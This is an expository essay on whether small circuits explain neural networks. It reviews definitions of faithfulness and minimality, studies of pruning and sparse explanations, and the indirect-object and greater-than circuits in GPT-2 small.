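# Whether a Small Circuit Is an Understandable Explanation of a Neural Network

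## What a circuit is, and three properties it can have separately

A neural network is a long calculation whose weights, the numbers it multiplies by, are set by training rather than by a programmer. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, which successive layers multiply and add until the last layer produces an answer. Anyone with the weights can reproduce every step exactly, but there are millions or billions of steps, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network gave that answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to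 reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

Much of this work takes one behaviour at a time. Researchers pick something the network does well, look for a small part of the calculation that is enough to produce that behaviour, and offer that part, called a circuit, as the explanation. They generally prefer smaller circuits. But the claim that a person can understand a circuit once it has few enough parts needs an argument, because the number of parts leaves out what the parts are and how they combine.

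### Units and edges

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition of a circuit that most later work follows. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes, or units, are terms in the calculation. An edge joins two units when the output of one affects the other. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the units and edges) that produces a given behaviour.

Researchers choose what counts as a unit in a circuit. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a unit might be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information from one word position to another), or a whole MLP layer (a block of neurons that works on each position separately). GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 156 units if each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers counts as one, but the MLP layers alone contain 36,864 neurons.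 Saying that a circuit has twenty units therefore means very little unless the reader knows what kind of unit is being counted, and a circuit can have fewer units just because the researcher chose larger ones.

### Cutting a circuit out, and scoring it

To see what a circuit does alone, one has to switch off every unit outside it, but the remaining units still need values in place of the outputs they received from those units. Ablation replaces a unit's activation, the value it outputs on a given input, with a value that lacks the information of interest. Zero is the obvious replacement, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later units rely on an earlier unit's average value as a kind of constant, and zero is an arbitrary substitute for it.

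*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) replaces a unit's activation with an average. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The average is taken over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. It preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name stands in a given position, but removes information about which name it is. Another option is to paste in the activation from a single different input. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the test replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted sentence that produces very different behaviour. If the model still answers Mary, the circuit passes. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test often corrupts more than 95% of them.

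Researchers use the same operation to search for a circuit. They start at the output and work backwards, ablating one unit or path at a time and keeping those that matter. Programs can now do much of this, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that the programs only find the subgraph. Someone still has to work out the role of each remaining unit, and that may never be done.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the full model. Wang and colleagues measure it with logits, the raw scores a language model gives each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. For each sentence they subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's, then average the differences over many sentences to get F. The full model M has F(M) = 3.56. When everything outside the circuit C is ablated, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is 0.46, or 13% of F(M), so they report that the circuit achieves 87%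 of the model's performance.

This does not guarantee that the circuit matches the model on each input, because F is an average and errors can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, but the circuit gives the two names equal logits on the second sentence. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some circuits approximate a model well on average but poorly on individual inputs, and that the score also depends on how the ablation is done. One stricter score uses KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, to compare the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses the term functional faithfulness for whether a circuit can perform the task by itself, and concludes that circuits from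 earlier patching methods do poorly on it.

A circuit can also outperform the model it is meant to describe. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. In that study, 79 attention heads by themselves keep about 60% of the model's margin on the task, while a larger set of 189 heads does better than the intact model. The heads outside the larger set must, on balance, have been pushing the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that omits them is an incomplete description of the model.

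Wang and colleagues also require completeness and minimality. Completeness means that the circuit still behaves like the full model when the same units are ablated in both. They motivate this requirement with a hypothetical model containing two identical circuits joined by an OR, so that either one is enough. Finding only one of them gives a perfect faithfulness score, though half the mechanism is missing. Ablating the circuit that was found reveals the omission, because the full model still works using the other one. Minimality means that every unit in the circuit is necessary, a property also called sparsity, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes.

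Minimality comes in grades, all relative to whichever faithfulness test one has picked. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four:

- quasi-minimal: the circuit contains at least one part whose removal breaks it;
- locally minimal: removing any single part breaks it;
- subset-minimal: removing any set of parts breaks it;
- cardinally minimal: the smallest faithful circuit there is.

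A circuit can contain unnecessary units even when no single unit can be removed without harming its answer. For example, if two units cancel each other out, removing either one leaves the other's output uncancelled and makes the answer wrong, but removing both changes nothing. A search that tests one unit at a time will therefore keep both.

### Units that stand for more than one thing

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers who hoped to interpret networks neuron by neuron kept finding such units, and Sharkey and colleagues note the same problem in attention heads.

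The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do as long as few features are present at once. For example, two neurons span a plane, and three features can share that plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. The overlap does little harm if only one feature is usually present. But each neuron corresponds to one axis of the plane, so at least one neuron will respond to more than one feature.

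If features are directions and not neurons, researchers can try to find those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the activations of one layer of the larger network. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any given input, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, which is called an SAE feature. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce the next layer's activations, so it can replace a step of the computation, while an SAE only redescribes the activations at one point.

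Features reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary raised its language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Circuits built from features therefore often include error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reconstruct. An error node has no label, and any share of the circuit's computation may pass through it.

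### The argument for fewer edges

The argument for sparsity starts from the limits of human readers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists limited memory and processing power among the differences between people and the systems they study. Most people can follow five interacting quantities at once but nobody can follow ten thousand, and experiments on people can measure how steeply understanding declines between those numbers.

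In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue that dense connections make it hard to break a network into pieces and explain what each one does. Their example has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, which makes 37 nodes and 336 edges. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so nothing marks where one piece ends and the next begins, and there are 2^336, or about 10^101, possible sets of edges. In a sparse network, a neuron might connect to only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer, and those connections mark out a piece that can be studied on its own.

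The large number of possible edge subsets is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one searches by trying them all. Ablating the edges one at a time takes 336 runs. The argument about boundaries does not depend on that number. To study part of a graph, a person needs it to have few connections to the rest, and removing edges is the most direct way to achieve that.

But Merry and colleagues also give the main reason for caution. A regression on five variables is easy to understand because it adds up five factors. A regression on 10,000 variables has the same form, and one can still say what each coefficient does, but knowing that 10,000 factors add up doesn't help a reader understand the model. They conclude that explaining the parts is separate from explaining how the parts combine. Someone could know that one part computes the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure without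 knowing whether the model adds or multiplies them. They also allow that a model with very many variables may be explainable if the variables fall into meaningful groups. The grouping would then make the model easier to understand without changing the number of edges.

Training for sparsity can also make the features themselves worse concepts. SAE training rewards having few features active at a time. Suppose one feature means "begins with e" and another means "elephant". The word "elephant" then activates both. Training can reduce this to one by changing the first feature to "begins with e, except elephant", which is sparser but a worse concept. Sharkey and colleagues describe this effect, known as feature absorption, and conclude that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability. They are discussing sparsity of activations, which differs somewhat from sparsity of edges, but the caution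 applies to both. Even *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which is more hopeful about sparsity, acknowledges that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability.

### Three toy graphs

A circuit can have three distinct properties. It is sparse if it has few of the available units or edges. Its units are interpretable if a person can describe briefly and correctly when each one is active and what it does. Its algorithm is intelligible if a person can state the procedure the circuit carries out and predict its output on new inputs.

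A graph with two inputs, one output and two edges can compute y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In this example, x1 is 1 when a text contains a question and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise. The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when both inputs are 0, 0 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. So y is the AND of the inputs, and the output unit means "a question in French". This graph has all three properties, and I suspect it is roughly what most people picture when they hear that a circuit is small.

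Suppose the formula and both edges stay the same, but x1 now fires for a question or a web address, and x2 for French or a recipe. When y = 1, there are four possible reasons: a French question, a French text with a web address, a recipe with a question in it, or a recipe with a web address. The graph is as sparse as before, it still computes AND, and a person who knew both meanings of each input could still predict y for a new text. But they could no longer tell from an active unit alone which of its meanings applied. Each added input of this kind doubles the number of possible reasons, so ten would give 2^10, or 1,024.

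The last graph is a clock. It has 24 units, one for each hour, and each unit excites the unit for the next hour, with 23:00 leading back to midnight. That rule explains all 24 edges, even though the graph has twelve times as many edges as the AND graph. If we shuffle the edges so that each unit excites the unit for some arbitrary other hour, the graph still has 24 edges and every unit keeps its clear label, but the only way to explain the edges is to list them.

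In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that counting entities treats a very complex object and a very simple one as one entity each, which is why this measure misses the ambiguous inputs. The clock shows the opposite failure, where a simple object looks complex. Listing its edges takes about 220 bits, since each edge names two units out of 24. The rule "add one, and wrap around at 24" is short, and it would be hardly any longer for a clock with 1,440 units, one for each minute, although that clock would have sixty times as many edges.

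*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies description length to SAEs by counting the bits needed to send both the feature activations and the decoder that turns them back into the network's activations. Including the decoder matters because a dictionary with a separate feature for every input would be as sparse as possible, with one feature active at a time, but its decoder would be enormous.

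### Whether the explanation is true

None of the three properties makes an explanation correct. The faithfulness score above compares outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their paper on the philosophy of explanation, call behavioural faithfulness. They also define a stronger condition, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives at each layer to closely match the model's own activations there, over the inputs in question. Only the stronger condition can distinguish two procedures that give the same answers by different steps.

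The AND graph shows that a description can match a network's outputs without matching its computation. When both inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals x1 × x2, so the claim that the network multiplies its inputs would get a perfect behavioural score on that data. But when both inputs are 0, the network computes −1 just before the ReLU, and multiplying 0 by 0 involves no such step. The claim also fails to predict the output when both inputs are 0.5, where the network outputs 0 but the product is 0.25.

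A circuit cut out of a real network still has to pass this test, even though its units are the model's own. Researchers' account of what those units do is a hypothesis, and so is the claim that the intact model relies on them and not on duplicates elsewhere. Testing the account requires changing an intermediate value and checking whether the result matches the prediction. For example, if 1 is added to the sum before the ReLU when only x1 is on, the AND account predicts that y goes from 0 to 1. The multiplication account makes no prediction because it doesn't include that sum.

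## Pruned image classifiers and short price formulas

If cutting connections makes a network easier to understand, the remaining units might become easier to label, or people who look at the smaller model might get better at predicting its output. Researchers tested both ideas between 2018 and 2024, mostly on image classifiers and price formulas. None of these experiments uses a language-model circuit, but they isolate the effect of sparsity better than most later work.

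### Cutting connections in ResNet-50

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, usually to save memory or computing time. Many networks can lose most of their weights this way without becoming less accurate. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked how pruning affects interpretability and considered three possibilities. Pruning might make no difference. It might help, by removing extra weights that obscure a simpler function. Or it might hurt, by forcing the network to compress its concepts into forms that people can't recognise.

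Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, after training it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, chosen by size, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. (The paper describes removing the largest weights, presumably a slip, since the procedures it cites remove the smallest.) The reset comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could match its accuracy if trained alone. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained (0.8^8), and accuracy still matched the original. With about 10% left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and it fell faster after that.

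To count interpretable units, they used network dissection, which compares where a unit responds in an image with where a concept appears. The test images, a set named Broden, have pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks the image regions where the top 0.5% of its activations occur. It then divides the number of pixels in both the marked regions and a concept's label by the number in either. If this ratio is above 0.05 for some concept, the unit counts as interpretable.

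That threshold is low. Suppose a unit responds strongly on 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 2,000, and the two overlap on 150. The ratio is 150/2,850, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 85% of its strong responses fall on something else. A polysemantic unit can therefore pass, while a unit with a clear role fails if Broden has no label for it. But the same threshold applies to the network before and after pruning, so comparing the two is still informative.

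Frankle and Bau dissected the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three networks that started from different random weights. The numbers of interpretable units and distinct concepts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts. So a network that had lost five-sixths of its weights was as accurate as before, and its units were no easier to label.

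The number of interpretable units held steady, but some units lost or changed their labels. After pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only a little over half of the original units therefore kept their labels. The total had barely fallen by then, so other units must have acquired labels during retraining.

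Pruning single weights removes edges but leaves every unit in place, so it is a fairly clean test of whether fewer edges give more interpretable units. In ResNet-50 they did not. Frankle and Bau caution that removing whole units might give a different result. If the removed units were unnecessary, the share of interpretable ones could rise without any unit changing. Frankle and Bau tried only one network and one way of retraining, and they did not test whether the network had become easier to break into pieces, the benefit Merry and colleagues expect from sparse connections.

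### Labels that appear without training

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, did see the number of interpretable units rise with pruning. They pruned ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of eight stages they trained the network, removed 40% of its weights and reset the rest to their initial random values. They counted interpretable neurons before any retraining, when every weight was either random or zero. The share of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers still grew from stage to stage.

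Since the surviving weights were random, the gain must have come from the choice of which weights to remove. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) recounts that researchers first found lottery tickets by training the full network, pruning it, and then removing the same weights from the untrained version. The pattern of removed weights therefore retains some of what the network learned in training. Khan and colleagues link their result to an earlier proposal that choosing such a pattern is a kind of learning.

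The two results conflict less than they seem to. Khan and colleagues compared random networks with and without zeros, while Frankle and Bau compared fully trained ones. The concepts that appeared in the random networks were simple ones such as colours, and the number of texture neurons fell. Khan and colleagues also used a different labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using a model trained on images and text. Their experiment shows that pruning can turn some unlabelled neurons into colour detectors, but it gives no reason to think that pruning makes the units of a fully trained network easier to label.

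The same paper shows that the number of labelled units can change a lot without any pruning. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues trained networks to recognise places, adding a term to the training objective that rewards covering many different concepts. With this term, the average number of interpretable neurons in the second-to-last layer rose from about 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but fell from about 544 to 361 in ResNet-50. Accuracy rose slightly in both.

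Few studies have followed up on this work. Four years after Frankle and Bau, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) noted that researchers had still paid little attention to explanations of pruned networks, and *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) asks the broader question in its title. The assumption that sparsity helps interpretability remains common. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which concerns language models, describes sparsity as a way to simplify circuits and make them easier to interpret.

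### Two inputs or eight

The inputs to a price formula are quantities like square footage and the number of bathrooms, so it doesn't have the labelling problem. That makes it a good way to test whether people understand a model better when it has fewer parts.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage. The other used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's multipliers, while others got its prediction without them.

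In the two-input version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. The eight-input version kept those two multipliers and added six more. Except for one apartment near the end of the test, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so everyone got the same advice and only the presentation of the model differed.

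In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the other groups. People who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula. The researchers had not predicted this, but it happened again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. These results fit the argument from human limits, since the formula helped people only when it was short.

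Being able to predict the model did not change how people used it. On ordinary apartments, the estimates of people who saw the two-input formula differed from the model's predictions by about as much as those of people who saw the eight-input black box. People's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, so they would have done better to follow it. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their initial guess towards the model's prediction, and also found no significant difference between those groups.

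The researchers also wanted to know whether people would notice when the model was wrong, so the last two apartments had odd layouts. They invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, needed or not, so its price was far too high. The formula shows why, but people who saw it corrected the price less than people who saw a black box.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and found the same thing. The difference essentially disappeared when a message told participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. That would also explain why the formula did no such harm in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment before they saw a model. People can know what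 a formula will output without knowing whether the output is sensible, which in this case depends on knowing something about apartments.

### When shorter explanations make no difference

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to compare two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important inputs and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. The charts showed between 1 and 19 inputs, and the researchers found no evidence that this number affected people's choices. In a statistical model of whether each answer was correct, its estimated effect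 was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

They present this as a test of how far the apartment-price result generalises. I think it is a weak test of sparsity, because it shortened the chart but left the model unchanged. People could also hardly make the judgement it required. They answered correctly 54.8% of the time with charts of random bars, against 50% for guessing, and only 61.6% of the time with the best method, SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. Because the explanations helped so little, their length couldn't have mattered much.

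Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose that sparsity matters most when people are short of time. Their participants diagnosed imaginary aliens as healthy or sick from measurements such as glow. An explanation gave each measurement a weight, and a person could predict the diagnosis by multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding the results. Sparse explanations set some weights to zero, which left fewer multiplications, and in this task they still described the diagnosis accurately.

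Nofshin and colleagues first ran the study on small decision trees that simulated users. Trees that could use only the two largest weights did best with sparse explanations, while trees without that limit did equally well with sparse and full ones. The evidence from people under time pressure is weaker. Across all participants, no difference between explanations was significant. Sparse explanations beat full ones only among the better-scoring half of each group, and the median group size was ten, so that comparison involves about five people on each side. Sorting people by their scores afterwards can also exaggerate a difference between groups, so I would treat the time-pressure effect as a plausible hypothesis.

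Sparse explanations were worse for another task, in which participants decided whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. A sparse explanation can give a weight of zero to a trait that has a small but real effect, and participants needed to see that effect. They did best with the most accurate explanations.

### Names without sparsity, and sparsity without names

So far, sparsity has helped people predict a model whose parts already had names, but pruning has not helped people name parts that lacked them. Two other human studies give some reason to doubt that a model needs both few parts and named parts to be understandable, as these results might suggest.

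*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a model with a great many parts, each of them the weight of a single word. The model added up these weights to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants who had seen the weights during practice correctly predicted its output on new reviews 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who had not, which is no clear improvement. But they were better at editing reviews to make the model less confident, lowering its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. They seem to have learned what some words do without being able to add up all the weights, much like a reader of the 10,000-variable regression that Merry and colleagues describe. Memory may also have mattered, because participants could no longer see the weights during the test, whereas the price formula stayed on the screen.

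*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) studies image classifiers whose features have no names. A classifier such as ResNet-50 ends in a decision layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues kept the features and replaced this layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 of them per class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

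They then tested whether people could predict the classifier's choices. Participants saw pictures of five randomly chosen features that the decision layer used for some class, along with their weights. Without being told what the class was, they picked which of three photographs best matched it. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer. Guessing would give 33%.

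Part of the gain arises because five features are roughly a fifth of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but a tiny part of those the original layer uses. Showing only the original layer's most important features doesn't solve this. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in each layer, the original's accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the sparse layer's dropped from 72.2% to 69.8%. A short list of features from a dense model omits much of what the model does, which is another reason not to read too much into the chart lengths in the Airbnb study.

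So people need to be able to recognise the parts, even if the parts have no names. Wong and colleagues note that pictures of features from standard image models are often hard to make out, so the examples in their main paper come from networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. This training tends to produce features that look more like things people see.

Sparsity did help with labels in one way. Wong and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern that a feature responds to, and people succeeded in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. The sparse layer had selected features that were easier to describe, but it had not made any feature clearer, since both layers draw on the same 2,048. This is compatible with Frankle and Bau's result, because pruning weights throughout a network does not select units in this way.

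Wong and colleagues also fitted a sparse layer to a language model that classifies comments, which other researchers had retrained to stop it from treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The features that counted against toxicity contained many such words, so they tested the model by adding "christianity" to toxic comments that it had correctly flagged. This changed the sparse version's verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and the original dense version's 62.2% of the time on the same comments. An explanation from the sparse version had therefore led to a correct prediction about the original model.

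### Who reads the circuits now

Two searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people read a language-model circuit and then tried to predict what the model would do, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Crowdworkers have rated how interpretable single features are, but those ratings don't test whether people understand the algorithm that the features carry out together.

Recent papers often use a language model as the reader instead. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model work with graphs of the features that influence a model's answer. It sorted the features into labelled groups, a task that can take a researcher one or two hours. They then gave another language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and asked which feature belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for groups made by people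 and 80.8% for groups the first language model made from the 50 most influential features. *ADAG* (2026) also uses a language model to interpret circuits and to check the interpretations.

Outside circuit research, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a language model predict another model's answers from explanations of that model's behaviour, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to make such predictions. The second paper cites evidence that prediction scores rise and fall with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is.

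But a language model is a poor substitute for a person for testing whether size makes a circuit harder to understand. Nofshin and colleagues warn that language models may retain and apply complex explanations in ways that real users can't. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the score rose to 93.4% when the language model grouped all of the graph's roughly 585 features instead of the top 50. The judge saw one group at a time, so the score could rise even if the whole graph became harder for a person to understand.

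## Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small

Every part of the formula in the price studies already had a name, whereas a circuit found in a language model usually starts as a list of unnamed parts and connections, and researchers have to work out what each part does. Two small tasks in GPT-2 small show how much work that takes. Researchers first worked out the circuits for both by hand, and later used the results to test programs that search for circuits.

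One is the name task from Wang and colleagues, called indirect object identification (IOI). In the earlier example, where Mary and John go to the store and John gives somebody a drink, the model should answer Mary. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Researchers also use a simplified version of IOI on models trained with few nonzero weights. The other task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the next two digits should be above 32. The score is the total probability the model gives to later years minus the total it gives to the start year and earlier ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% out of a possible 100%.

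### The step that ACDC automates

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow behind studies like these. Researchers pick a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to score it, and decide what counts as a unit. Then they patch activations repeatedly, removing every unit and connection that the behaviour doesn't need. Finally, they form and test ideas about what each unit in the remaining subgraph does.

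Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), does only the patching. It needs normal prompts and corrupted ones. For greater-than, the corrupted prompts give a start year ending in 01, so that almost any later year is a valid answer. The program starts with the whole graph and runs this loop:

1. Take the units one at a time, from the output back towards the input.
2. For each edge into that unit, cut the edge temporarily, by replacing what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
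3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the cut graph, and compare it with the divergence before the cut.
4. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold, τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

Suppose the divergence is 0.100 and τ is 0.010. Cutting one edge raises the divergence to 0.104, an increase smaller than τ, so ACDC removes that edge. Cutting the next would raise it to 0.150, so ACDC keeps that one. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit, so the size of an ACDC circuit depends partly on the researcher's choice of τ.

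The program tests each edge once, and the order of the tests can affect which edges it keeps. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, cutting the first one tested does no harm, and the program must then keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result on one of their tasks.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges (0.2%). Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and the 68 covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the IOI task, one run kept only heads that Wang and colleagues had also identified. But ACDC tended to miss heads that push against the right answer, and it recovered them only with very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the handmade circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison, since the people who made them report gaps in their own understanding.

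### Twenty-six heads, sorted by hand

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues argue that together they carry out a short procedure:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced one attention head's output at a time, along a single path through the network, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. A few late heads had a large direct effect on the answer. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier words, and three of these late heads gave an average of 59% of theirs to the right name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

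The researchers tested this by passing many different names through each head's weights alone. The same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the Name Mover Heads, and then looked for whatever steers them towards Mary and away from John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 do this. Repeating the search one stage further back, and checking each group's attention, they arrived at seven classes:

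| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attends to the first one and passes on its position |
| Induction | Passes on the same position, using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | Carries this to the end of the sentence and steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
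| Name Mover | Copies the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copies the name if someone ablates the Name Movers |

A list of edges shows none of this. The backup heads surprised researchers, who found that ablating all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over.

The procedure passes a modest test of intelligibility by correctly predicting errors on a new kind of input. If the model discards repeated names, it should make more mistakes when a passage repeats both names. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure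 was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. But taken literally, the procedure leaves no name to output when both are repeated, and the model still ranked Mary above John more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

They also list what they did not explain. They did not analyze the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. They do not know why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do. The circuit is also incomplete by their own standard, because when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, they found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

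The names may also be too coarse. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split each head's weights into singular directions. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple, non-overlapping maps, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. Ahmad and colleagues then learned which directions a task needs by penalising both mismatch with the model's predictions and the number of directions kept. Only a few directions in the Name Mover Heads mattered for IOI, and those did several overlapping jobs. Some were hard to interpret. "Copies the remaining name" may still be a good summary of the head, but a graph that shows the head as one unit doesn't show how many jobs it does.

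### Opening the MLP layers

The IOI analysis could leave out the MLP layers because attention heads do most of the observable work of moving names. An analysis of the greater-than task has to include the MLP layers because the model uses them to compare two numbers.

Hanna and colleagues found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). With everything else receiving corrupted input, it scored 72.7% on their measure, or 89.5% of the full model's score. They multiplied each unit's output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final state into word scores, which shows which years' scores the unit raises or lowers. The heads raise the score of the start year, so they seem to carry "32" to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after it, and layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty. Layer 8 acts mostly through its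 effect on the other three layers.

At this level, one can describe the whole circuit in a sentence: the heads fetch the start year, and the late MLP layers raise the probabilities of the years that follow it. This attributes the behaviour that Hanna and colleagues wanted to explain to four of the model's layers, but it doesn't explain how a layer raises those probabilities.

Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 separately. Most had almost no effect. The important ones each raised some years and lowered others, but none of them compared the years. They explain that no single neuron could, because a neuron has a fixed pattern of effects on the output words, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. Comparing years requires a cutoff between raised and lowered years that moves when the start year changes.

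Several neurons together can shift the cutoff to match the start year. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of the years 33 to 60 and another raises those of 61 to 99. If both are active when the start year is 32, and only the second is active when it is 60, their sum favors only later years in both cases, though neither neuron computes "greater than" alone. In layer 10, the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of the comparison, and including more neurons makes it sharper.

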